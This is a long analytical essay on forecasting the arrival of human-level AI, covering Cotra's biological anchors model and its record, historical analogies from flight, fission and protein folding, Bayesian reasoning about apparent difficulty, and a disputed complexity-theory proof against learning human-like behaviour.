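Large language models need far too much data. A 13-year-old has heard something like 100 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 100,000 times as many words. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager also learns by seeing and touching things, and the models learn more subjects and languages. But it suggests that people have a much better way of learning. The models' need for data matters in any field where little text exists.

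However, a trained model can learn quickly from material in its prompt. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model could then translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The original training was the slow part, much as evolution was for humans.

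The other weakness is that Gemini retained what it learned about Kalamang only while the material stayed in its prompt. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't get better at a job by doing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this is the main reason models hadn't replaced more office workers. Employees are useful largely because they learn from their mistakes and get to know the business, and written instructions can't replace that learning.

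Developers get around the problem by having agents keep notes and read them later. The METR results suggest that these notes work fairly well within one project, because an agent can hardly finish a task that takes a person 27 hours without keeping track of what it has found. It is much less clear whether they work over months in the same job. Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for employees fits Patel's argument, but the models could also have failed for other reasons, such as vague instructions or poor judgement.

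If better notes and more training aren't enough, researchers will have to find a better learning method, and that might require real insight. As with backpropagation, they could recognise such a method by testing whether the systems it trains do better, without being able to explain what those systems had learned. They might also get the idea from the brain. Byrnes expects this, so he accepts something close to premise 3. But he also thinks that once a system of this kind does anything impressive, it would take at most 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence.

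## Brain size as a measuring stick: the biological anchors forecast

Some forecasters use animals to predict AI progress without needing to understand how animal cognition works. They use a nervous system to estimate how much computation a set of abilities requires, then ask when engineers will be able to afford that much. A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology for this purpose.

### How much computation a brain does

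Moravec made an early estimate of this kind in *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, which scientists understood better than the rest of the brain. From his experience with computer vision, he judged that a program would need about a billion calculations a second to do a retina's job. He multiplied this by about 10,000 to get $10^{13}$ calculations a second for the whole brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

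In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that Moravec was nearly right about the hardware, but treats Moravec's book as a failed forecast that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. Readers replied that Moravec had forecast only the hardware for that date. Elsewhere in the book, Moravec predicted that machines would reach human equivalence in about 40 years, or 2028.

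Later forecasters mostly use a figure from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His central estimate is $10^{15}$ operations a second. His colleague Ajeya Cotra explains the reasoning in an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021). Each synapse passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to 1 to 10 arithmetic operations. A brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so processing inside the neurons would matter only if each neuron needed more than a thousand times as many operations as each synapse. Cotra thinks the result could be wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) either way.

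The same method works for other animals. If $S$ is the number of synapses, $r$ the signals per synapse per second and $c$ the operations per signal, a nervous system does

$$S \times r \times c$$

operations a second. The table assumes that $r = 1$ and $c = 10$ for every species. The synapse counts for the bee, mouse and human are only rough.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Operations per second |
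|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 5,000 | $5 \times 10^4$ |
| Fruit fly (brain) | 139,000 | $5 \times 10^7$ | $5 \times 10^8$ |
| Honeybee | 1 million | $10^9$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Mouse | 70 million | $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ | $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$ |
| Human | 100 billion | $10^{14}$ | $10^{15}$ |

By this count, computers passed the worm in about 1960, before Brenner had chosen it to study, when IBM's 7090 could do roughly 100,000 operations a second. The count may be too low, because the worm's neurons mostly pass on smooth signals. If a model has to update every connection 1,000 times a second, it needs about $5 \times 10^7$ operations a second. The Cray-1 supercomputer could do that in 1976, ten years before Brenner's group published its map. Fifty years later, nobody has a complete working model of the worm, so computing power can't be the main thing that modellers lacked.

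Hartsfield's ratio of 20 billion human synapses to every worm synapse is also the ratio between the last row of the table and the first. The fastest computers increased in speed by that factor in about fifty years, reaching $10^{15}$ operations a second in 2008, although the same ratio seems hopeless to anyone who has to trace and measure the synapses.

Computers didn't become intelligent when they reached the brain's estimated computing power, because they also needed the right program, and finding that program may take far more computation than running it.

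### Cotra's model

Cotra tried to estimate how much computation that search would take. She published her model in September 2020 as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that many of its numbers might still change. The model forecasts transformative AI, which she defined as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years. This differs slightly from human-level general intelligence, but she thought a program that could do any remote employee's work would be transformative.

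Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a program with the methods of 2020. She began with Carlsmith's figure for the brain and multiplied it by ten. A transformative program might need somewhat less computation than a whole human brain, but human designs are often less efficient than nature's. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and takes more resources to make.

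She then considered six ways of getting from a brain to a training cost. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) lists her medians and the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
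| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after minutes to days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after days to decades | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | What all our ancestors' nervous systems did | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

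The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Thirty-two years is about $10^9$ seconds, so a brain doing $10^{15}$ operations per second does $10^9 \times 10^{15} = 10^{24}$ operations while growing up. Cotra's median is much higher, and she gave the anchor little weight, because programs had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. She also thought that if training took so little compute, somebody would probably have done it already.

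For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ of our ancestors were alive at any time since the first neurons, and that the average one did as much computation as a nematode worm. A total of $10^{41}$ operations over 1.2 billion years, or about $4 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, works out at a few thousand operations a second for each animal. Even this total could be too low if evolution was unusually lucky on Earth, as the observation selection effect allows.

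The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. For these, the cost of training is

$$C = F \times D \times H,$$

where $F$ is the computation the network does in the time a person would take to process the same information for one second, $D$ is the number of examples it needs, and $H$ is the effective horizon length. The horizon is how long, in those same seconds, the network has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. A program that predicts words gets feedback after every word. One that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first. With $F = 10^{16}$, about $10^{14}$ examples and a horizon of $3 \times 10^4$ seconds (roughly a working day), $C$ is $3 \times 10^{34}$, her median for the medium horizon. Cotra extrapolated the number of examples from existing networks, but she had no good way to measure the right horizon. She let it range from one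 second to $10^9$ seconds, and called it one of the largest uncertainties in the model.

The model then asks when somebody could afford this. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to grow quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She had the price of computation halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years. While all three trends last, they multiply the effective computation available by about

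$$2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2.5} \approx 2.5$$

each year. Let $A(t)$ be the effective computation that a project can afford in year $t$, $R_i$ the uncertain requirement under anchor $i$, and $w_i$ that anchor's weight. The probability that training is affordable by year $t$ is then

$$P(t) = \sum_i w_i \Pr\big(R_i \le A(t)\big).$$

As $A(t)$ grows, it exceeds more of the possible requirements, so the model produces a distribution of dates. It gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model was too optimistic about the next few years, when a lack of data or testing could cause delays, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when researchers would probably have found another approach. In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040, mostly because of further thought and discussion rather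 than new events.

### Bees as a check

If brain computation is a good measure of what AI needs, programs that use as much computation as a small animal's brain should already have similar abilities. Cotra claimed that image-recognition networks were about as good as bees at visual tasks while using about as much computation. Eleni Shor tested this claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021), which she wrote as an intern at Open Philanthropy.

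Shor relied on a 2004 experiment in which bees flew into a maze, saw a sample picture and then chose among four others, with sugar water as the reward for a correct choice. The bees first practiced finding an exact match for about three days, earning around 80 rewards each. When the correct choice was then a different picture from the same category, such as another landscape, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is impressive for an animal that probably saw each picture at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels.

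Networks usually choose among five categories, and Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% on such a test. The network that came closest scored 72.8% after seeing one example of each category. It also seemed to use less computation than a bee, though the bees needed far fewer practice tasks. Shor concluded that neither was clearly better and that this broadly supported Cotra's approach. Shor also concluded that transformative AI might need slightly less computation than Cotra assumed.

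That is mild support at best. Shor chose the task largely because researchers had tested both bees and networks on it, and the result depends enormously on the task. Shor estimates that a person adding two numbers uses a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer does. The bees also had to fly through the maze, which no image-recognition network can do. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if computation were what mattered, supercomputers should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders. So the measuring stick works reasonably well for recognising pictures, but it would have led us to expect much better robots than we have.

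### The 20-watt objection

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the comparison is meaningless. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that this is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that the argument from computation sounds better only because we know less about that difference.

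Yudkowsky thinks the arrival date of strong AI depends on three things: how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the first. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, so any estimate based on today's methods will probably be too high. He particularly scorned the assumption that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years. At that rate, algorithms would have improved only about fiftyfold between 2006 and 2021, so someone with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computation should have been able to match anything deep learning had achieved by 2021. He also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, which fits Cotra's 2020 forecast, whose median was 2050.

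In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI reliably improved as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if its consumption was now within a few orders of magnitude of the human brain's. He thought computation met conditions like these. This is a good reply because it gives us a way to check whether brain computation is relevant. But the evidence that more computation improves AI is much better than the evidence that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain.

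Karnofsky also read the model as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. Once somebody can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have built transformative AI either that way or by a cheaper route. Karnofsky could therefore accept Yudkowsky's point about growing knowledge as a reason to expect AI earlier than the model's date. Yudkowsky had already objected that the brute-force route might not work at all. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

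### How the forecast has fared

Scott Alexander reviewed the model's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra was right about most of what her critics disputed. Much as she had expected, companies spent enormous sums on data centres, and AI kept improving as they used more computation. But most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and her original median looks about twenty years too late.

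Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress, which Yudkowsky had mocked. She assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while later data suggest about 200%, or a factor of three. She had relied mainly on a study of how much less computation newer programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Progress on such an easy task turned out to be much slower than progress at the frontier. She had also rounded the figure down, and openly said that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

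A small difference in yearly growth makes a large difference to the date. Alexander puts the growth in effective computation that Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, expected at a factor of 3.6 a year, and the actual growth at 10.7. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above probably because it includes the rapid rise in spending before 2025.) Getting from GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's range means crossing about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes

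$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years.}$$

Counting from 2020, that is 2042 or 2032. The full calculation gives similar dates. Davidson's version of the model, which also allows AI to speed up AI research, had a median of 2043. John Crox got 2030 when he put the newer growth figures into it. According to Alexander, dropping every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates.

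GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train. The largest model of mid-2025, xAI's Grok 4, took an estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$. Because algorithms improved threefold annually over the five years between them, that is equivalent to about $10^{29}$ operations with 2020 algorithms. At the same pace, the largest models of late 2026 would be at around $10^{30}$, which is past the median for the lifetime anchor but well short of the median for the short-horizon anchor.

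Alexander thinks METR's results have ruled out the shortest horizons, because models that can do tasks that take people hours are not yet transformative. But METR measures the length of the tasks models can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the wait for useful feedback during training. Language models learn mostly by predicting one token at a time, and some can now do tasks that take people more than a day. If anything, this suggests that long tasks don't always require long horizons in training, which would favour those of Cotra's anchors that require less compute.

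No transformative AI exists yet, so although the corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion, it can't be checked against an outcome. An early arrival would count against the original forecast if it is read as a central estimate of 2050, but not if it is read as Karnofsky's upper bound. The forecast's probability distribution was probably too narrow, since Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, warned about this in 2022, pointing out that Cotra treated the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms as fixed numbers although she was very unsure of them.

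### Compared with the worm argument

The worm argument is harder to score because its proponents seldom gave probabilities or made intermediate predictions. Hartsfield was right that mind uploading wasn't close. But someone who applied the argument to AI in 2020 would have had no reason to expect that more chips and data would soon produce programs that prove theorems, whereas Cotra's model depended on AI continuing to improve in this way.

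Her model allows for the worm argument. If building human-level AI requires an understanding that nobody has, then none of the six anchors is high enough, and the right answer lies in the 10% she set aside. Anyone who concludes from the worm that AI is very far off is in effect putting nearly all the weight on that possibility. Progress since 2020 has made this harder to justify, though it would be easier to justify if language models stopped improving well short of human ability no matter how much computation they used.

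The biological anchors forecast is also easier to correct than the worm argument. When Cotra's figure for algorithms turned out to be wrong, Crox could replace it and get a new date. The worm argument, like Allen's essay, has no figure to replace, so we wouldn't know how far to move the forecast if researchers spent forty more years on the worm or completed a model of it tomorrow.

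## Flight, fission and protein folding: judging difficulty before the method is known

People who use the worm argument can rarely say how much work remains before human-level AI. They infer that it is far off because nobody knows how to build it. People have made the same inference about many other problems, and we can check how well it worked for the ones that have since been solved.

### Flight

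In August 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright went home from Kitty Hawk discouraged because their new glider had produced much less lift than they expected. In a November 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur recalled telling Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". They flew on 17 December 1903. In another account, quoted by Mississippi State University, Wilbur said only that men would not fly within the brothers' lifetime. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, the version Time prints. All three recollections date from after the brothers had succeeded.

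Wilbur's public remarks at the time were more useful. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), a talk to engineers in Chicago on 18 September 1901, he said that flight posed three problems: wings, engines, and balance and steering. He considered the first two largely solved and thought the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved the third. He was too confident about wings, and the brothers spent that autumn testing about 200 small ones in a wind tunnel. But within weeks of his gloomy remark, he had a short and fairly accurate list of what was missing. By his own account, he had been gloomy because of the time and money they had spent and how much work remained.

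The astronomer Simon Newcomb had a physical argument. In *The Outlook for the Flying Machine*, published in October 1903, he pointed out that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. Each square metre of wing then has to carry twice the weight, so a machine big enough for a person is at a disadvantage compared with a bird. The geometry is right, but the lift of a wing is

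$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the wing area, and $C$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the larger machine can carry twice the load per square metre by flying $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ times as fast. For a similar design, that takes about 1.4 times as much power per kilogram. So Newcomb had found a reason why flying machines need light, powerful engines, and engines were improving.

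Writers often quote Newcomb's suggestion that flight might be a problem "with which man can never cope". They usually leave out that he thought people might well discover forces in the twentieth century that would let them fly between continents. He doubted that the materials and engines of 1903 were good enough, and eight weeks later the Wrights proved him wrong.

Two weeks before Newcomb's article, a *New York Times* editorial used evolution to estimate how long human flight would take. As quoted by IFLScience, it supposed that a bird might need 1,000 years to evolve flight from rudimentary wings, or 10,000 years from none, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years. The Wrights drew the opposite lesson from animals. According to American Heritage, after reading a book on birds they could see nothing about a bird that people couldn't build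 on a larger scale. According to Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur also testified that he took hope from how many very different kinds of animal can fly. The Wrights made better use of biology, because if evolution has found many designs that work, engineers don't have to copy any particular one.

### Fission

In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the method he was discussing, bombarding atoms with particles, which used far more energy than it released. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until December 1938, so the people who sometimes describe him as dismissing it are mistaken. Rutherford missed the possibility of a self-sustaining reaction, which occurred to Leo Szilard shortly after Szilard read a report of the speech.

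Early in 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". By Leo Szilard's account, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi answered ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Within weeks, experiments by Szilard, Fermi and others showed that fission releases extra neutrons. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

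Fermi's estimate wasn't clearly a mistake, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. It was about a physical fact rather than a date, and he changed his mind when he could measure it.

Fission also shows how little visible warning there can be. If each fission causes $k$ further ones on average, a single fission leads to an expected $k^n$ after $n$ generations. After 1,000 generations, that number is about 0.00004 if $k = 0.99$, so the reaction dies out, but about 21,000 if $k = 1.01$. An observer who judged progress by the pile's power output would have seen almost nothing until the end, although one who knew $k$ could have followed it all along.

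### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape determined largely by their order. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how many shapes are possible. If each of 100 links can take only three positions, there are $3^{100} \approx 5 \times 10^{47}$ shapes. Trying them all at $10^{13}$ a second would take about $10^{27}$ years, yet many real proteins fold in less than a second.

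Since 1994 biologists have held a contest every two years in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and about 90 is as accurate as an experiment. On the hardest proteins, the best teams scored around 40 in 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said that in some sense the problem was solved. The structural biologist Janet Thornton said she had begun to think it wouldn't be solved in her lifetime, and Wilbur Wright had thought much the same about flight.

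AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without searching through Levinthal's shapes or following the chain as it folds. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over half a century. It also compares each protein with related ones in other species, because amino acids that mutate together often touch in the folded shape. It is less reliable for proteins that don't settle into a single shape. Biologists still have no full theory of how a chain reaches its final shape. AlphaFold could predict the shape without one, but it needed a huge collection of good data, which worm modellers don't have.

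### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky made flight and fission standard examples in discussions of AI timelines with his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He was answering people who wanted to delay AI safety work until human-level AI was visibly close. He argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it tells everybody that everybody else knows about the fire. In a 1968 experiment, students alone in a room filling with smoke reported it 75% of the time, but those with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky expected that AI would never have such an alarm. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* points out that machines have since passed several proposed thresholds, including chess, Go and the Turing test, without producing agreement that general AI was imminent.

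Yudkowsky argues that when people say something is "fifty years away", they usually mean something like "I don't see how to do it". They can't see how when a solution is fifty years off, and often still can't when it is two years off. He had made the general point in a 2007 essay, *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*: ignorance about a phenomenon is a fact about one's state of mind, not about the phenomenon. Calling intelligence mysterious therefore doesn't tell us how much work remains.

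He adds that the date of an invention depends on the people who know most, whereas most forecasters have only average knowledge. *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* recounts an extreme example, in which many people went on doubting the Wrights for years after they flew in 1903. Researchers who spend months getting a program to work also naturally feel that the field is hard, but a few years later better tools may let a student do the same thing in a week.

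Yudkowsky also suspected that many confident forecasts of long timelines weren't based on any model. He asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away dishes without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to.

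Both predictions held, though language models reached 90% on the schemas in 2019, soon after the deadline. So the experts could make correct short-term predictions when asked. The silence is better evidence against their confidence about the following decades than against their ability to predict the short term.

Yudkowsky overstates his case when he says nobody can predict such developments in detail. People who projected measurable quantities, such as the price of computation, have done fairly well. He also acknowledged that people who said flight was decades away were often right. His argument is a reason to distrust the feeling that a technology is far off, but it doesn't provide another estimate to use instead.

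### Kokotajlo's birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (January 2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applies the history of flight to arguments about the brain. He imagines a debate in the late 1800s. An optimist says that once engines deliver as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, people will work out the details of flight within a few years. A pessimist replies that birds flap, that nobody knows how they soar or keep their balance, and that evolution needed a huge number of generations to produce them. In the modern version, the optimist expects human-level AI soon after engineers can train a network the size of a brain for as long as a human lifetime, and the pessimist lists what brains have that artificial networks lack.

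The pessimist's facts about birds were true, and engineers still don't have a comprehensive theory of flapping flight. But data on historical engines, collected by Kokotajlo's research assistant, show that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle.

Kokotajlo's main point is that the human brain would look just as complicated even if a simple network ten times its size could do the same things. A brain that big would need too much energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal, so the same abilities had to evolve in a smaller one. A childhood ten times as long would provide more training, but too many children would die, so humans evolved instincts instead. Some of the brain's complexity may exist only to make us want to survive and reproduce. An engineer with a large data centre doesn't face these constraints.

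Kokotajlo therefore rejects arguments of the form "the brain has property X, we don't know how to give X to an AI, and X took evolution a long time, so AI is far off." Someone making such an argument would also have to show that AI needs X and that engineers won't find X soon after they have enough computing power. His own example is learning from little data. An AI that runs a company can't practise on millions of companies, and decades of research hadn't produced networks that learn as quickly as people. He thought this was a good argument but wasn't convinced, because in 1895 someone could have argued similarly about the energy efficiency of birds, which aeroplanes turned out not to need, or balance, which they needed but which wasn't that hard to achieve.

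To repair the worm argument in the same way, its proponents would have to name something we don't understand about the worm and show that human-level AI requires it. One candidate is the wide variety of neurons in real brains, which artificial networks lack. But computational neuroscientists told Quanta Magazine that this lack is acceptable.

Flight supports the optimist less clearly than the engine data suggest. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine that produced more than 50 horsepower, while the Wrights' engine weighed about the same and produced 12. Langley's machine still crashed into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo would say that insight determined who invented the aeroplane, but that the decade depended on engines. That is plausible, but flight is only one case. Kokotajlo himself calls it weak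 evidence, and he wanted somebody to check whether it was typical of inventions with a biological model.

### Problems that looked easier than they were

Fusion power is the standard example of a problem that proved harder than experts expected. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Physicists knew that fusion powers the sun, and they had already set off a hydrogen bomb. John Lawson had worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and for how long. But hot plasma kept escaping from magnetic fields in ways they hadn't foreseen. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, though the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies a grid with electricity.

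In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind (quoted in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). In 1965 he predicted that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Dalrymple, a later optimist, gave a 99.8% probability that a worm would be simulated by 2020.

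Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction, whether it was made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts', and predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. The study is good evidence that people have had little idea when human-level AI would arrive, but not that they are usually too optimistic, because until human-level AI exists, only predictions that were too early can be proved wrong.

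The example of flight has the opposite bias. Now that aeroplanes exist, the doubters look foolish, and people enjoy repeating what they said. If thousands of experts say "fifty years" about hundreds of problems, a few will say it just before somebody succeeds, even if the estimates are good on average, and those few end up in collections of bad predictions.

A fairer test would use a list of problems that somebody drew up before knowing the answers, such as the seven especially hard mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman solved one within three years, but no other was solved for more than two decades. As Williams recounts, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. Others remain open, including P versus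 NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. So even among problems that experts had singled out as hard, the wait has ranged from three years to more than 26. Seven problems in pure mathematics are too few to give a rate for inventions in general.

### How much evidence is apparent difficulty?

Suppose there are only two possibilities: a problem is ten years from a solution (near) or fifty years (far), and we start with even odds. Suppose also that 95% of far problems look remote to experts, but so do 80% of near ones. If this problem looks remote, Bayes' rule gives

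$$P(\text{far} \mid \text{looks remote}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.54.$$

The probability of the far hypothesis has risen from 50% to about 54%, and the average wait from 30 years to just under 32. These changes are small because experts usually judge near problems remote too, with a probability of 0.80, compared with 0.95 for far problems. The size of the update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, which is about 1.19. In his argument about the brain's complexity, Kokotajlo in effect claims that this ratio is close to 1.

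Experts' failure to see a route to a solution is poor evidence that the solution is far off. Seeing one is much more informative, because it raises the probability that the solution is near to $0.10/(0.10 + 0.025) = 80\%$.

Nobody has measured these percentages, and they surely vary between fields. If only 20% of near problems looked remote, the same observation would raise the probability of the far hypothesis to 83%. The 20% figure may be realistic for projects that need long and visible preparation. For example, if nobody has a design for a new kind of particle collider, it is safe to say that nobody will switch one on within ten years. Human-level AI would be more like such projects if it clearly needed a part that takes decades to make.

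Asking more pessimistic experts adds little evidence, because experts in a field mostly lack the same knowledge for the same reason. If their judgments were independent, ten experts who each thought the problem was far from solved would multiply the odds by $1.19^{10}$, or between five and six, and bring the far hypothesis to about 85%. Forty years of reports that the worm is unsolved aren't independent either. They would be stronger evidence if large, well-funded teams with good data had tried and failed, as they have with fusion.

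A specific list of missing parts, like the one Wilbur Wright gave in Chicago, would also be better evidence, if it came with some measure of how quickly people are acquiring them. A forecaster who had correctly predicted earlier steps would deserve more trust too, as would a trend in a quantity we have reason to think matters.

None of this supports short timelines. In the example, apparent difficulty still slightly favours the far hypothesis, so anyone who had put 90% on it for other reasons would now put 91% on it. If the worm argument is weak, we should mostly go back to what we believed without it. A case for human-level AI soon needs separate evidence, such as what language models can already do even though nobody fully understands them.

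### A theorem about human-like behaviour

A proof that a problem is hard would be much stronger evidence than an impression. Van Rooij and colleagues, mostly cognitive scientists and computer scientists, say they have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a human mind on the surface.

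Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$. For many problems, the best known methods take a number of steps that grows like $2^n$. When $n = 100$, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

In the paper, a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can sample perfect, error-free examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and human behaviours. Each situation $s$ is a string of $n$ ones and zeros. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that people might show in situation $s$. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, to find a program $A$, no longer than a fixed limit, for which

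$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and $\varepsilon(n)$ is a margin that can be very small. The method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces inputs with yes-or-no answers, and we know that either some short, fast program always gets the answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on data from the source, test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this enough times to be confident. If the best program beat chance, a perfect one must exist, and otherwise it doesn't.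 That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia can't have such a method.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out that the argument works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. But Ingenia wanted to learn from one particular source, human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for instance, and writers mostly follow grammar. A method could therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on the sources that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

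To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also establish that machines can't learn to label those photographs, but they have labelled them well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no efficient method can learn every function that is easy to compute, and computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but hard to learn, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

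One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, so no machine can learn some parts of human behaviour. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations, and if the data include the written steps, or code for the same algorithm, learning may become easy. Leaving those out would make the task hard but artificial. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and the theorem doesn't settle the question either.

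A problem can be intractable in general without a practical solution being far off. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that results in complexity theory are mainly about fully general solutions and how the computation they need grows with the size of the problem. They don't establish how much computation a particular task of a particular size will take. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* argues from the general difficulty of finding proofs that AI won't radically change how hard it is to settle important open questions. AI then helped to settle several in 2026. Finding proofs in general is as hard as it ever was, but the theorems that mathematicians care about are not a random sample of all possible theorems. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances are bringing most of the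 practical benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while leaving cryptographic codes unbroken.

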